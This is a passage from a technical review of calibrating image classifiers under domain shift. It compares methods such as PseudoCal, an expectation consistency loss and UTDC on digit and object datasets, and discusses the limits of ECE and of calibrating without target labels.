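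On SVHN the reductions were much larger, from 28 points for ResNet20 to 39 for DenseNet40. But confidence can't have fallen as far as exact ratios would have lowered it. Suppose the ratio were 10 on a source image and 0.1 on a photograph, the two ends of the usual range. If the source image had a margin of 16 after multiplication by the ratio, a photograph with the same original logits would have a margin of 0.16 and a confidence of 11.5%. The uncalibrated DenseNet40 was right on at most about 19% of the SVHN images, so if the robust version was no more accurate, underconfidence can account for at most 19 points of its 42% ECE, and at least 23 points come from overconfidence. Either the estimated ratios on SVHN were less extreme than this, or the original logits were larger on photographs than on handwriting.

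LeNet-5's remaining ECE, measured at 23.7%, could come from either too much confidence or too little. Its accuracy may have been as high as 38%, and at that accuracy a confidence of 10% on every image would have given an ECE of 28%.

This method can make a network underconfident because it treats unfamiliarity as a sign of error, so it lowers confidence even on unusual images that the network classifies correctly. In reliability diagrams for three collections of object images, Wang and colleagues found that the method's curves were closer to the diagonal than those of temperature scaling, but on the underconfident side.

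They also tested it on ImageNet-V2, which they split into five groups by the share of people who agreed with each image's label. In the group with the least agreement, the ECE was 26.9% for the ordinary network, 26.2% with a source-fitted temperature and 1.3% with the robust method. The robust method's ECE was below 0.4% in the other four groups. Errors that small are hard to explain, because the whole dataset has only about 10,000 images. In groups this small, chance variation in each bin's accuracy would normally give even a perfectly calibrated classifier a larger ECE.

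Their only result on the shift from MNIST to SVHN concerns accuracy. FixMatch trains a network on unlabelled images, using the network's own confident predictions as labels. With 40,000 labelled MNIST images, it reached 26.5% accuracy on SVHN, and 31.0% when it used the robust predictions to select which labels to train on. The robust confidences apparently separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better.

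### Mixing pairs of target images

A temperature fitted directly on target images would avoid density ratios, but it needs a substitute for the labels. Mozafari and colleagues made an early attempt in 2019. Their method counts each image fully towards the digit the network predicts and partly towards the others, according to their odds, and minimises the log-likelihood loss with these weights. The user must know how common each digit is in the target. On MNIST digits that they had rotated, moved or covered with noise, the squared error of the probabilities came close to that of a temperature fitted with target labels. They did not test a shift from handwriting to SVHN, where the method would give full weight to the wrong digit on 70% of the images if the classifier's accuracy were 30%.

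Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *PseudoCal*, also start from predicted labels but don't apply them to the original images. That would be useless, since every prediction agrees with itself and the loss would push the temperature to zero. They mix pairs of target images with different predicted labels, pixel by pixel:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = 0.65\, x_i + 0.35\, x_j$$

The method passes the mixtures through the network and fits an ordinary temperature to the results. A mixture counts as correctly classified if the network predicts the same label for it as for $x_i$, the image with the larger share. The method needs only the network and the target images, so it also works when the source data are private or lost.

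A fitted temperature balances right and wrong predictions, so two sets of images with the same pattern of right and wrong predictions at each confidence level should get about the same temperature. Hu and colleagues expect the mixtures to reproduce the real target's pattern because they assume that images of one class form a dense group and that the boundaries between classes run through sparse regions (the cluster assumption). An image deep inside its group is probably classified correctly, and adding 35% of another image won't change the prediction, but an image near a boundary is more often misclassified, and mixing easily pushes it across that boundary.

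What the method measures is therefore how stable the predictions are. In the simple model with equal margins, suppose that the mixtures have the same margin as the real target images. The fitted temperature then brings the confidence on both to the agreement rate, the share of mixtures that keep the prediction of their main image. The calibration gap that remains on the target is

$$\text{gap} = \text{agreement rate} - \text{accuracy}$$

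A network with 70% accuracy is well calibrated afterwards if mixing changes 30% of its predictions. At 30% accuracy, mixing would have to change 70% of them. If it changed only 15%, the gap would be 55 points.

This calculation uses no true labels from either domain, so the network in the earlier example, which classifies every photographed 4 as a 1 and every 1 as a 4, would get the same temperature as a network that classifies both correctly. The predicted labels don't all have to be right, but the wrong ones must mostly be those that change when the images are mixed. The result also depends on the mix ratio. If the main image's share were close to 100%, nearly every prediction would stay the same after mixing, and if it were close to 50%, about half would. Hu and colleagues use 65% throughout, whatever the accuracy on the target.

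Their own experiments show how well this can work on networks already adapted to the target. These are average ECEs on the clip art in Office-Home, with each of the other three styles as the source.

| Adaptation method | Accuracy | Uncalibrated | Source-fitted temperature | PseudoCal | Target-fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATDOC | 52.4% | 22.4% | 17.5% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| MCC | 47.5% | 23.1% | 16.3% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
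| BNM | 53.7% | 39.9% | 30.3% | 16.0% | 2.5% |

The three networks are about equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain why PseudoCal worked much less well with BNM. A likelier reason is that BNM trains the network to make confident predictions on target images. This moves images away from the decision boundaries whether or not their predicted labels are right, so even wrong predictions become harder to change.

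Something similar probably happens on SVHN. PseudoCal reduced ECE there by 10 to 20 points, to between 48% and 65%. If DenseNet40 classified 10% to 19% of the images correctly, its mean confidence after calibration was still about 75% to 84%. When the network mistakes a photographed 5 for a 1 because of the stroke beside it, blending the image at 65% weight with another image may leave that stroke as the strongest feature.

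Low accuracy alone doesn't make the method fail. Hu and colleagues report substantial improvements even at a target accuracy of 30%, and Dong and colleagues' results on sketches support this. Of three large networks trained on ImageNet photographs, DenseNet161 had the highest uncalibrated ECE on sketches, 69.1%, so its accuracy was at most about 31% if it was overconfident throughout. PseudoCal reduced that ECE to 13.2%. Mixing must have changed most of the wrong predictions, which is more plausible with a thousand categories, many of them similar, than with ten digits.

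On the handwritten targets, PseudoCal brought the ECE below 10% for every network. The misclassified images there are more likely to be ambiguous digits, such as a 4 that is almost closed at the top, and adding a faint second digit to such an image can easily change the network's prediction.

### A loss that compares the domains at each confidence level

The other two methods in the table of digit results don't use predicted labels on the target. Dong and colleagues base their expectation consistency loss on the condition described earlier, that source and target images with the same confidence must have the same average probability of being classified correctly. That probability is unknown for unlabelled target images, so they add a second output to the network to estimate it.

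The extra output, called a classification head, sits on top of the backbone, the layers that compute the features. In the version for top-label calibration, the head estimates $\hat{c}(x)$, the probability that the network's prediction for image $x$ is right. It learns from source images labelled 1 if the network's prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong, while the backbone stays frozen. Dong and colleagues then calibrate the head on source images with Soft-ECE.

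The loss sorts the images of both domains into the same $B$ confidence bins and compares the average estimates:

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{n_j^t}{n^t}\, \left| \frac{1}{n_j^s} \sum_{x \in S_j} \hat{c}(x) - \frac{1}{n_j^t} \sum_{x \in T_j} \hat{c}(x) \right|$$

Here $S_j$ and $T_j$ are the source and target images in bin $j$, $n_j^s$ and $n_j^t$ are their numbers, and $n^t$ is the total number of target images. The loss weights each bin by its share of the target images. Suppose half the target images have a confidence near 90% and half near 50%. If the average estimates in these two bins are 92% and 55% for the source images and 60% and 45% for the target images, the loss is 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.21.

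Training adds this loss to the ordinary one, weighted so that the two terms matter about equally. Two changes make the new loss usable with gradient descent. The first replaces the hard bins with soft ones, as in Soft-ECE.

The second change deals with small batches. Dong and colleagues train on batches of 100 images, which with 15 bins would leave fewer than seven per bin on average. Two averages over so few images are almost never equal, so their absolute difference is positive even if the domains are perfectly consistent, and the gradient is biased. The method therefore stores a running average for each bin and domain and updates it slightly with each batch. The training loss pulls the estimate for each image towards the stored value of its bin. If the stored values don't depend on the current batch, the batch gradient is unbiased.

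Dong and colleagues prove that the number of images needed to estimate the loss is proportional to the number of bins and to the inverse square of the permitted error, as it is for the ECE. Halving the permitted error therefore requires four times as many images. The proof assumes that the head outputs the true probabilities, so it covers errors from having few images but not errors in the head.

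The loss reduced the ECE of LeNet-5 on SVHN from 61.9% to 21.5%. Accuracy rose by only 1.65 points, so it explains little of this reduction. If the uncalibrated network was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence must have fallen by at least 39 points. Also on SVHN, accuracy rose by 2.1 points for ResNet20 and fell by 1.2 for DenseNet40, so their changes in calibration also came almost entirely from confidence.

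### How much the extra head can know about SVHN

The head has never seen a labelled street photograph. When SVHN is the target, it learns from MNIST and USPS which predictions tend to be wrong, and its estimates for photographs are extrapolations. How much this matters follows from a short calculation. Let $A_{s,j}$ and $A_{t,j}$ be the real accuracies in bin $j$ of the source and the target, and $\hat{C}_{s,j}$ and $\hat{C}_{t,j}$ the average estimates of the head. The triangle inequality gives

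$$|A_{s,j} - A_{t,j}| \;\leq\; |\hat{C}_{s,j} - \hat{C}_{t,j}| + |A_{s,j} - \hat{C}_{s,j}| + |A_{t,j} - \hat{C}_{t,j}|$$

Training reduces the first term on the right, and calibrating the head on source images keeps the second small. Nothing controls the third term, which is the head's error on target images, so the classifier can be badly miscalibrated on the target even when the loss is zero.

A group of SVHN images might have a confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 30%, a calibration gap of 65 points, while source images at the same confidence are right 95% of the time. If the head's average estimate for the SVHN images is also 95%, the loss for this group is zero from the start and the gap stays at 65 points. If the estimate is 50%, the loss is 0.45, and training can remove it in two ways. It can lower the confidence of the SVHN images to 50%, where source images have the same estimate,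 which reduces the gap to 20 points. Or it can change the features so that the head's estimate rises to 95%, which leaves the gap at 65 points.

The second route is possible because the classifier and the head share a backbone, but this also makes them likely to be wrong about the same images. If the stroke beside a photographed 5 produces the features of a handwritten 1, the classifier predicts a 1 and the head has no information indicating that the prediction is wrong. The head also has few wrong predictions to train on. If the classifier got 1% of the roughly 67,000 training images in MNIST and USPS wrong, the head would have about 670 such examples, all of them handwritten.

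Dong and colleagues tested mild extrapolation on artificial data. They drew the source points evenly from a square with sides of length 5 and the target points from the same square shifted by 1 along both axes. This put 36% of the target points outside the source square, where the head had no labels. The expectation consistency loss still had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared. But those target points lay in a narrow strip along the edge of the source square, and the labelling rule continued smoothly across it. The shift from handwriting to street photographs is much larger.

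The digit results fit the view that extrapolation limits the method. The ECE was 5% to 9% on the handwritten targets, where the merged source contains other handwriting, and 21% to 38% on SVHN. The networks can be well calibrated on SVHN, as they were after Soft-ECE training with SVHN labels. But the large reductions on SVHN also show that the head was less overconfident than the classifier, because otherwise minimizing the loss would not have lowered the confidence.

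Other causes, such as incomplete training or a poor balance between the two losses, could account for part of the remaining error. Someone with SVHN labels could separate these from errors in the head by comparing the head's average estimate in each bin with the real accuracy. If the two differed by about as much as the remaining calibration error, the head would be the cause. A second test would be to train the head on labelled photographs and change nothing else. If the head is the cause, the ECE should fall to a few per cent.

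### Matching confidence to an estimated accuracy

A method can also estimate the accuracy on the whole target set and choose the temperature so that the average confidence matches it. This makes sense because the calibration gap depends only on averages. If the accuracy on SVHN is 29.6% and every image has a margin of 4.35, a temperature of 3.3 brings the confidence down to 29.6%. If every margin is 12, the temperature has to be 9.0. The method can measure the margins on the target images, so large margins don't cause the problem they do for a temperature fitted on the source. However, any error in the estimated accuracy causes an equal error in the average confidence.

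Penso's doctoral thesis, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2025), turns this idea into a procedure called Unsupervised Target Domain Calibration (UTDC). It takes a classifier, a labelled validation set from the source and unlabelled target images, and works as follows.

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the source, $A_s$, and estimate its accuracy on the target, $\tilde{A}_t$.
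2. Sort the source images by confidence into bins with equal numbers of images, and measure the accuracy $A_{s,m}$ in each bin $m$.
3. Sort the target images into the same number of equally large bins, and estimate the accuracy in each as $\tilde{A}_{t,m} = A_{s,m}\,\tilde{A}_t / A_s$.
4. Try a range of temperatures, and keep the one with the smallest average difference between $\tilde{A}_{t,m}$ and the mean confidence in the target bin.

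The third step assumes that accuracy falls by the same factor in every bin. Penso checked this on one shift between Office-Home styles and found similar factors. For an MNIST classifier, the assumption implies that accuracy on SVHN barely varies with confidence. Park and colleagues' classifier is 99.1% accurate on MNIST and 29.6% accurate on SVHN, so the factor is 0.30. Even if all 89 of its mistakes on the 10,000 MNIST test images fell into the lowest of 15 bins, its estimated accuracy on SVHN would be 26% in that bin and 30% in the other fourteen.

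The bins still matter when margins vary across the target images. Suppose that half the SVHN images have a margin of 12 and half have a margin of 3, with an accuracy of 30% in both groups. A temperature of 6 brings the mean confidence to 30%, but the two groups have confidences of 45% and 15%, so the ECE is about 15%. Minimising the difference between confidence and accuracy bin by bin gives a temperature of about 9 and an ECE of about 8%, which is close to the lowest ECE that any single temperature can achieve.

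Penso tested UTDC on networks trained with three versions of adversarial feature alignment, and ran it with both estimated and exact target accuracy. The errors in the table are ECEs computed with the same number of predictions in each bin. The Office-Home figures are averages over nine pairs of styles. VisDA is a shift from computer-generated images of objects to real ones.

| Dataset | Alignment | Uncalibrated | Source-fitted temperature | UTDC, estimated accuracy | UTDC, exact accuracy | Target-fitted temperature |
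|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | DANN | 24.0% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Office-Home | DANN+E | 30.0% | 15.4% | 7.8% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Office-Home | CDAN+E | 31.3% | 16.7% | 7.9% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| VisDA | DANN | 33.2% | 26.5% | 13.1% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| VisDA | DANN+E | 31.8% | 18.7% | 6.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| VisDA | CDAN+E | 29.9% | 23.4% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

On VisDA with DANN, the wrong accuracy estimate accounts for almost 11 of the 13 points. With the exact accuracy, UTDC was about as good there as a temperature fitted on target labels. But on the Office-Home shift from product pictures to real photographs, the DANN network still had a calibration error of 12.6% when UTDC used the exact accuracy, compared with 1.2% for the target-fitted temperature and 10.9% for the source-fitted one. Accuracy evidently did not fall by the same factor in every bin on this shift.

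UTDC also avoids the added overconfidence that a temperature below 1 can cause. On the shift from webcam to Amazon images in Office-31, a temperature fitted on the webcam images raised the DANN network's calibration error from 23.0% to 29.6%, while UTDC lowered it to 5.1%. UTDC uses a low estimate of accuracy on the Amazon images, so it doesn't raise confidence just because the classifier does well on webcam images.

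### Estimating accuracy on unfamiliar digits

The calibration then depends on the accuracy estimate, which Penso mostly gets from a regression method by Deng and colleagues. The method creates 50 altered versions of the source validation set by cropping, flipping, blurring and similar changes, and measures the classifier's accuracy on each. It also measures how far each version's features have moved from those of the original set, using a distance that compares their means and variances. A straight line fitted to the 50 points then predicts accuracy on the target images from their distance to the original set.

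For SVHN, the line would probably have to extend far beyond the altered MNIST images used to fit it. If accuracy fell from 99% at a distance of 0 to 60% at a distance of 20, the line would predict 40% at a distance of 30 and a negative accuracy beyond 51. Some of the alterations also don't suit digits, since a mirrored 3 is no longer a 3.

Average Thresholded Confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs no altered images. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source images below it equals the error rate on the source. The estimated target accuracy is the share of target images above the same threshold. When a digit classifier is accurate, few source images determine the threshold. The MNIST classifier of Park and colleagues made 89 mistakes on 10,000 test images, so the 89 least confident images would fix the threshold. The mean confidence over all 10,000 images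 was 99.92%, which implies a threshold of at least 91% but doesn't determine where between 91% and 100% it would lie. If the classifier's confidence is in that range for many SVHN images, the accuracy estimate could change a great deal with the exact threshold.

Estimating accuracy as the share of images above a fixed confidence threshold can be unreliable for MNIST classifiers on SVHN. The LeNet-5 in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* was right on 25.5% of the photographs but had a confidence above 70% on only 10.1%, so this estimate would be 15 points too low. Park and colleagues' classifier was right on 29.6%. Its mean confidence was 89.6%, which implies a confidence above 70% on at least 65% of the photographs, so the same rule would overestimate its accuracy by at least 35 points. Choosing a separate threshold for each network could reduce these errors,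 but confident mistakes would still be counted as correct answers.

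## How the methods rank, and what a low calibration error shows

Choosing the wrong calibration method raises ECE more on SVHN than on handwritten digits. Dong and colleagues tested eight methods that use no target labels. The table gives the highest and lowest ECE among the eight for each target and network, and compares the lowest with the uncalibrated ECE.

| Target | Network | Highest ECE | Lowest ECE | Difference in points | Lowest as a share of uncalibrated |
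|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 27.9% | 8.5% | 19.4 | 31% |
| MNIST | DenseNet40 | 23.6% | 9.2% | 14.5 | 39% |
| USPS | LeNet-5 | 23.1% | 8.1% | 15.0 | 35% |
| USPS | ResNet20 | 9.5% | 5.0% | 4.4 | 55% |
| USPS | DenseNet40 | 15.9% | 5.0% | 10.9 | 32% |
| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 63.7% | 21.5% | 42.2 | 35% |
| SVHN | ResNet20 | 68.1% | 36.8% | 31.3 | 54% |
| SVHN | DenseNet40 | 81.2% | 38.4% | 42.8 | 48% |

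For LeNet-5, the best and worst methods are 19 points apart on MNIST, 15 on USPS and 42 on SVHN, but the best method leaves about a third of the uncalibrated error on all three. For ResNet20, the best method leaves about half of the uncalibrated error on MNIST (7.9% out of 16.2%) and just over half on USPS and SVHN. DenseNet40 is the only network for which the best method leaves a clearly larger share of the error on SVHN, the hardest shift, than on the other targets.

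The methods' calibration errors differ more on SVHN mainly because there is more error to remove. If the worst method removes none of it and the best removes two thirds, the gap between them is two thirds of the uncalibrated error, so the gap grows in proportion to that error.

### The order changes with the shift

The expectation consistency loss had the lowest ECE in seven of the eight rows, but it led the next method by at most 3.6 points. The runner-up depended on the target. PseudoCal, which tests how stable the predictions are when images are mixed, beat distributionally robust learning by 3 to 13 points on MNIST and USPS but lost to it by 8 to 29 points on SVHN. All these differences are more than four standard errors. For ResNet20, the order also reverses between USPS and SVHN under class-wise or canonical calibration error.

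The size of the uncalibrated error doesn't explain the reversal. On the ImageNet sketches, Dong and colleagues measured uncalibrated ECEs of 56% to 69%, similar to those on SVHN, but PseudoCal had the lower ECE there, by 11 to 24 points. The order can also change between networks on the same target. On the cartoons in PACS, PseudoCal had an ECE of 2.2% with a DenseNet121, against 10.9% for distributionally robust learning. With a Wide-ResNet50, the figures were 16.2% and 8.4%. A user who knows only that a shift is large therefore can't tell which of the two methods to prefer.

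Park and colleagues compared a temperature fitted on source data, importance weighting, feature alignment, and alignment combined with weighting. They also found that the methods ranked differently on each shift.

| Shift | Lowest ECE | Second | Third | Highest ECE | Lowest as a share of uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | Weighting | Combined | Alignment | Temperature | 18% |
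| MNIST to USPS | Combined | Alignment | Temperature | Weighting | 51% |
| SVHN to MNIST | Combined | Alignment | Weighting | Temperature | 64% |
| MNIST to SVHN | Alignment | Combined | Temperature | Weighting | 7% |

Weighting alone was the best method from USPS to MNIST and the worst in the opposite direction. The combined method always ranked first or second, so it was the safest of the four in this study. The best method left between 7% and 64% of the error, with the smallest share on SVHN, so the consistent one-third left in the LeNet-5 results isn't a general rule.

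The two studies can't be merged into one ranking. Dong and colleagues mentioned the combined method of Park and colleagues as related work but did not test it. The only calibrator in both sets of digit results is the source-fitted temperature, which removed most of the calibration error on SVHN in one study and almost none in the other.

### A constant confidence can have an ECE of zero

The MNIST classifier of Park and colleagues classifies 29.6% of the SVHN images correctly. If it gave every image a confidence of 29.6%, all the images would fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, and the ECE, the one-sided ECE and the calibration gap would all be zero. But the confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check, because any cut-off would accept all of them or none.

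Choosing the constant requires knowing the accuracy on SVHN. A user with only MNIST labels would choose 99.1%, which gives an ECE of 69.5% on SVHN. But the constant requires no information about individual images, so a low ECE doesn't show that a method has that information.

Assigning every image the same confidence, even a poorly chosen one, can give a lower ECE than the tested methods. If the uncalibrated DenseNet40 of Dong and colleagues was overconfident in every bin, it classified at most 19% of the SVHN images correctly. A constant confidence of 10%, the lowest possible with ten digits, would then have given an ECE of at most 10%, compared with 38.4% for the best of the eight methods. For ResNet20, the same constant would have given an ECE of at most 22%, compared with 36.8% for the best method.

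Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, gave every ImageNet prediction the same confidence. They measured the mean accuracy of a vision transformer (85.1% accurate) on 10,000 labelled images and used it as the confidence for all 40,000 test images. They divided the remaining probability equally among the other 999 categories.

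| Calibrator | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.42% | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.59% | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Constant confidence | 0.18% | 1.45 | 0.275 |

Log loss is the average negative log-likelihood, and the Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities. Lower is better for both. The constant has by far the lowest ECE but the worst log loss and Brier score. None of these three calibrators changes the predictions, so comparing their accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

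The high log loss has two causes. Giving every prediction a confidence of 85.1% contributes 0.42, which is the log loss of using that constant to forecast whether the network is right. The other 1.03 comes from dividing the remaining probability equally among the other 999 categories, which adds $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$ for each of the 14.9% of images that the network gets wrong. Most of the loss therefore comes from losing information about the second and third most likely categories, rather than from the constant confidence.

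ECE can also make a useful method look bad. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating two kinds of uncertainty together, reports that a method called calibrate-then-pool ranked second on all the paper's measures combined but was among the worst by ECE.

### Calibration and sharpness

The Brier score adds up two different faults, poor calibration and a failure to separate images. The simplest version concerns only whether the predicted digit is right. Let $a$ be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a mistake, $A$ the overall accuracy, and $r(\hat{P})$ the accuracy among images with confidence $\hat{P}$, as before. Then

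$$E\bigl[(\hat{P} - a)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{E\bigl[(\hat{P} - r(\hat{P}))^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}} + A(1-A) - \underbrace{\text{Var}\bigl[r(\hat{P})\bigr]}_{\text{sharpness}}$$

The proof starts by squaring $\hat{P} - a = (\hat{P} - r) + (r - a)$. The cross term averages to zero because $a$ averages to $r$ among images with the same confidence. The average of $(r - a)^2$ is the average of $r(1 - r)$, which equals $A(1-A)$ minus the variance of $r$.

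The middle term depends only on accuracy, so a calibrator that keeps the predictions can't change it. The last term measures how much accuracy varies with confidence. It is zero when confidence is constant and largest when every confidence level contains only right answers or only wrong ones.

Park and colleagues give the corresponding formula for the whole vector of probabilities. In this formula, sharpness is the average squared length of the vector of true label frequencies among images that receive the same forecast. With ten digits, it ranges from 0.1, if all digits are equally common whatever the forecast, to 1, if the forecast always determines the digit.

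An invented example with an accuracy of 29.6% shows what each measure detects. The last column is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score and log loss here concern only whether the prediction is right.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
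| 29.6% on every image | 0% | 0.208 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 90% on a fifth of the images, 14.5% on the rest, both accurate | 0% | 0.117 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 99% on every right answer, 60% on every wrong one | 42.5% | 0.253 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The first two classifiers have the same ECE, although the second lets a user pick out a group of images on which it is 90% accurate. The second scores better on the other three measures. The third classifier has the worst probabilities but separates right from wrong answers perfectly, so a cut-off of 80% would catch every mistake.

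AUROC therefore can't replace a calibration measure. Afrin and Shihab prove that replacing each stated probability by a strictly increasing function of it leaves AUROC unchanged, so the same AUROC is compatible with good or bad calibration. The theorem doesn't quite apply to temperature scaling with ten digits, because the change in an image's confidence depends on the logit margins between the top digit and all the others. Suppose one image has a single rival digit 2.7 behind and the others far behind, while a second has all nine 5 behind. Their confidences are 93.7% and 94.3%, but a temperature of 2.5 reverses their order, giving about 75% and 45%.

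Chidambaram and Ge point out that the Brier score for right or wrong answers can look good even when a classifier is inaccurate. A digit classifier that is always wrong, with a confidence of 11%, scores 0.012, which looks excellent, but its Brier score over all ten probabilities is about 0.90. The right-or-wrong score is safe for comparing calibrators of one fixed classifier, since they all have the same accuracy. The score over all ten probabilities is better for comparing networks that differ in accuracy.

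### What the digit studies report

Neither digit study reports a Brier score, a log loss or an AUROC. Park and colleagues report the classification error, the ECE and the one-sided ECE. Dong and colleagues report top-label, class-wise and canonical calibration errors and the change in accuracy, but not the accuracy itself. A forecast that always gives each digit's base rate passes all three calibration tests, so adding the class-wise and canonical errors doesn't rule out an uninformative forecast. To keep such a forecast from looking good, Afrin and Shihab make the Brier score and log loss their main measures.

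The Brier score for right or wrong answers can't be lower than the square of the ECE. The published ECE for the uncalibrated MNIST classifier on SVHN therefore implies a Brier score of at least 0.36. A constant confidence of 29.6% would do better, scoring 0.208. So a very high ECE is strong evidence of bad probabilities, even though a low ECE does little to show that they are good.

The figures are much less informative after calibration. The source-fitted temperature brought mean confidence on SVHN to 39.6%. Assigning that value to every image would produce an ECE of 10.0%, and Park and colleagues measured 10.28%. Feature alignment brought the mean to 30.8%. Assigning that value to every image would produce an ECE of 1.2%, and the measured ECE was 3.90%. The confidences surely varied between images, but these numbers don't show that higher confidence went with higher accuracy.

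Reliability diagrams could help, because a rising curve means accuracy increases with confidence. Park and colleagues include diagrams that also show the share of images in each bin, so a reader could estimate sharpness from them. The diagrams come from one run out of ten and cover the uncalibrated classifier, the source-fitted temperature and the combined method. They don't cover alignment on its own, which had the lowest ECE on SVHN.

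### Bins and small test sets

ECE depends on the width of the bins. Wide bins can hide errors, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Narrow bins contain few images, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy raise the ECE. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) examined how the number of bins affects the ranking of methods and concluded that ECE can't properly evaluate recent calibration methods.

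Chance has little effect on the ECE measured on SVHN but a large effect on small test sets. A perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences are spread evenly over 15 bins would have an expected ECE of about 0.8% on the 26,032 test images of SVHN, 2.7% on the 2,007 images of USPS, and 11% on the 120 webcam images in Office-31. The best result of Park and colleagues on the webcam images was 13.5%, so chance could account for most of it.

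The largest calibration errors on the digit shifts don't depend much on the choice of bins. If every bin is overconfident, merging bins leaves the ECE unchanged, because no underconfident bins offset the overconfident ones. This is true of the uncalibrated results on all four digit shifts and nearly true of the temperature-scaled result on SVHN. The 3.90% ECE for alignment depends more on the bins, because some of them are underconfident. With a single bin, it could have been as low as 1.2%.

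Tomani and colleagues checked density-aware calibration with bins of equal size, a smooth estimate without bins and a class-wise ECE, and their conclusions held for all three. They also report that adding their method left the log loss about the same, so the probabilities as a whole did not improve as much as the ECE did.

### Runs, tuning and tests by a method's own authors

The standard deviations in the two digit studies measure different things. Park and colleagues calibrated the same classifier ten times, so their standard deviation of 0.01 points for temperature scaling on SVHN does not indicate how another MNIST classifier would do. The rows of their table also differ in classifier size as well as in the shift, since the hidden layer has 84 units when the source is MNIST, 32 for USPS and 256 for SVHN.

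An average over ten runs can also make an unstable method look more reliable than it is. On SVHN the combined method had a mean ECE of 8.57% with a standard deviation of 5.60 points, while the source-fitted temperature had a steady ECE of 10.28%. If the combined method's ECEs were roughly normally distributed, more than a third of its runs were worse than 10.28%. A user calibrates only once and, without target labels, can't tell whether that run was a bad one.

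Target labels can also influence results when researchers use them to choose settings. Park and colleagues avoid this with two rules. They start with as many hidden units as inputs and reduce the number until the training loss converges, and they stop the alignment when the discriminator's loss falls below a threshold such as 0.2.

Dong and colleagues tried five weights for their loss and compared the resulting ECE on the target. With MNIST as the target and ResNet20 as the network, the ECE ranged from 7.85% to 8.76%. They recommend giving the two losses equal importance, a natural default, which resulted in an ECE of 7.88%. With two of the five weights, their method had a higher ECE than PseudoCal, which had 8.22% on the same task. Such settings can change the ranking of methods with similar ECEs, but they are unlikely to explain a difference of 30 points on SVHN.

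The same study's source ECEs for three networks calibrated with Soft-ECE need checking. Dong and colleagues use them to show that calibration is much better on the source than on the target. But all three are identical, including the standard deviations, to the ECEs they list elsewhere for the same networks calibrated with target labels. The corresponding target ECEs are identical to those of the uncalibrated networks. Separate measurements are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the low source errors, such as 1.54% for ResNet20, may not be source errors. The comparison of the eight methods doesn't depend on these figures.

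Both digit studies test a method they propose, and in both that method ranks best or close to best. Researchers know how to set up their own method and may put less effort into the others. The methods also differ in the information they use. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, four of the eight methods use unlabelled target images. The other four do not, and they barely reduce the error on SVHN.

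Roschewitz and colleagues, who proposed no method of their own, show how much such a difference can matter. Energy-based calibration, which sets a temperature for each image from its logits, had beaten many other calibrators on artificially distorted photographs. But it had used texture images that the others hadn't, and its advantage disappeared once Roschewitz and colleagues gave ordinary calibrators the same images. They also chose the strength of their training penalties from results on source images, because a real user wouldn't have the shifted test set. Their study includes none of the four methods that use target images, so it gives reason for caution about the digit rankings but doesn't test them.

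Pampari and Ermon tested importance weighting on digits, and Wang and colleagues tested it on Office-Home. These tests are closer to independent checks, and neither fully agrees with the results of Park and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues were also comparing the method with their own, TransCal, and neither experiment repeats the shift from MNIST to SVHN, where the two digit studies disagree most.

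## What labelled target images add

On SVHN, Dong and colleagues' best method without target labels still left an ECE of 21.5% to 38.4%. Better methods might reduce that error, but determining how often a classifier is right requires some labelled target images, though even a small sample is enough.

### Two targets that look the same

Afrin and Shihab prove that a procedure using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data can't guarantee calibration in the target without assumptions about the target's labels. For every such procedure, there are two targets it can't distinguish, and its calibration error is at least 1/4 on one of them.

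The proof uses a target in which all the images are identical, so the classifier gives the same answer every time. In target A that answer is right with a probability of 25%, and in target B with a probability of 75%. The source data and the unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so the procedure must choose the same confidence $q$ for both. Its two calibration errors satisfy

$$|q - 0.25| + |q - 0.75| \geq 0.5$$

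and the larger one is therefore at least 0.25. A confidence of 50% achieves exactly this limit. The value of 1/4 depends on the probabilities in the example. If the answer were always right in A and always wrong in B, the same argument would give a limit of 1/2.

SVHN images can show parts of neighbouring digits, but each label refers to the digit in the centre. A second collection could contain the same photographs and label each with its leftmost visible digit instead. A classifier's accuracy could differ greatly between the two collections. MNIST images contain only one digit, so their labels can't show which rule applies, and neither can more unlabelled photographs of house numbers.

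Assuming covariate shift doesn't solve the problem either, because it determines the label probabilities only for images that can also occur in the source. Source labels for these photographs would rule out at least one of the two collections, but the photographs can't occur in the source, so both remain possible.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar limit for prediction sets, which list several possible labels for each image. Within each class, the sets must contain the true label with a chosen probability. Two targets with the same unlabelled images can need different cut-offs for including a class, so a rule that meets this requirement on both must produce unnecessarily large sets on one. Han and colleagues note that guarantees are still possible under assumptions that link the two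 domains, such as covariate shift or a bounded density ratio.

Both results concern the worst case, and SVHN is only one target. A method that uses no target labels can happen to do well on SVHN. Feature alignment had an ECE of 3.90% in Park and colleagues' experiments, but they needed SVHN labels to measure it.

### How low the error can go

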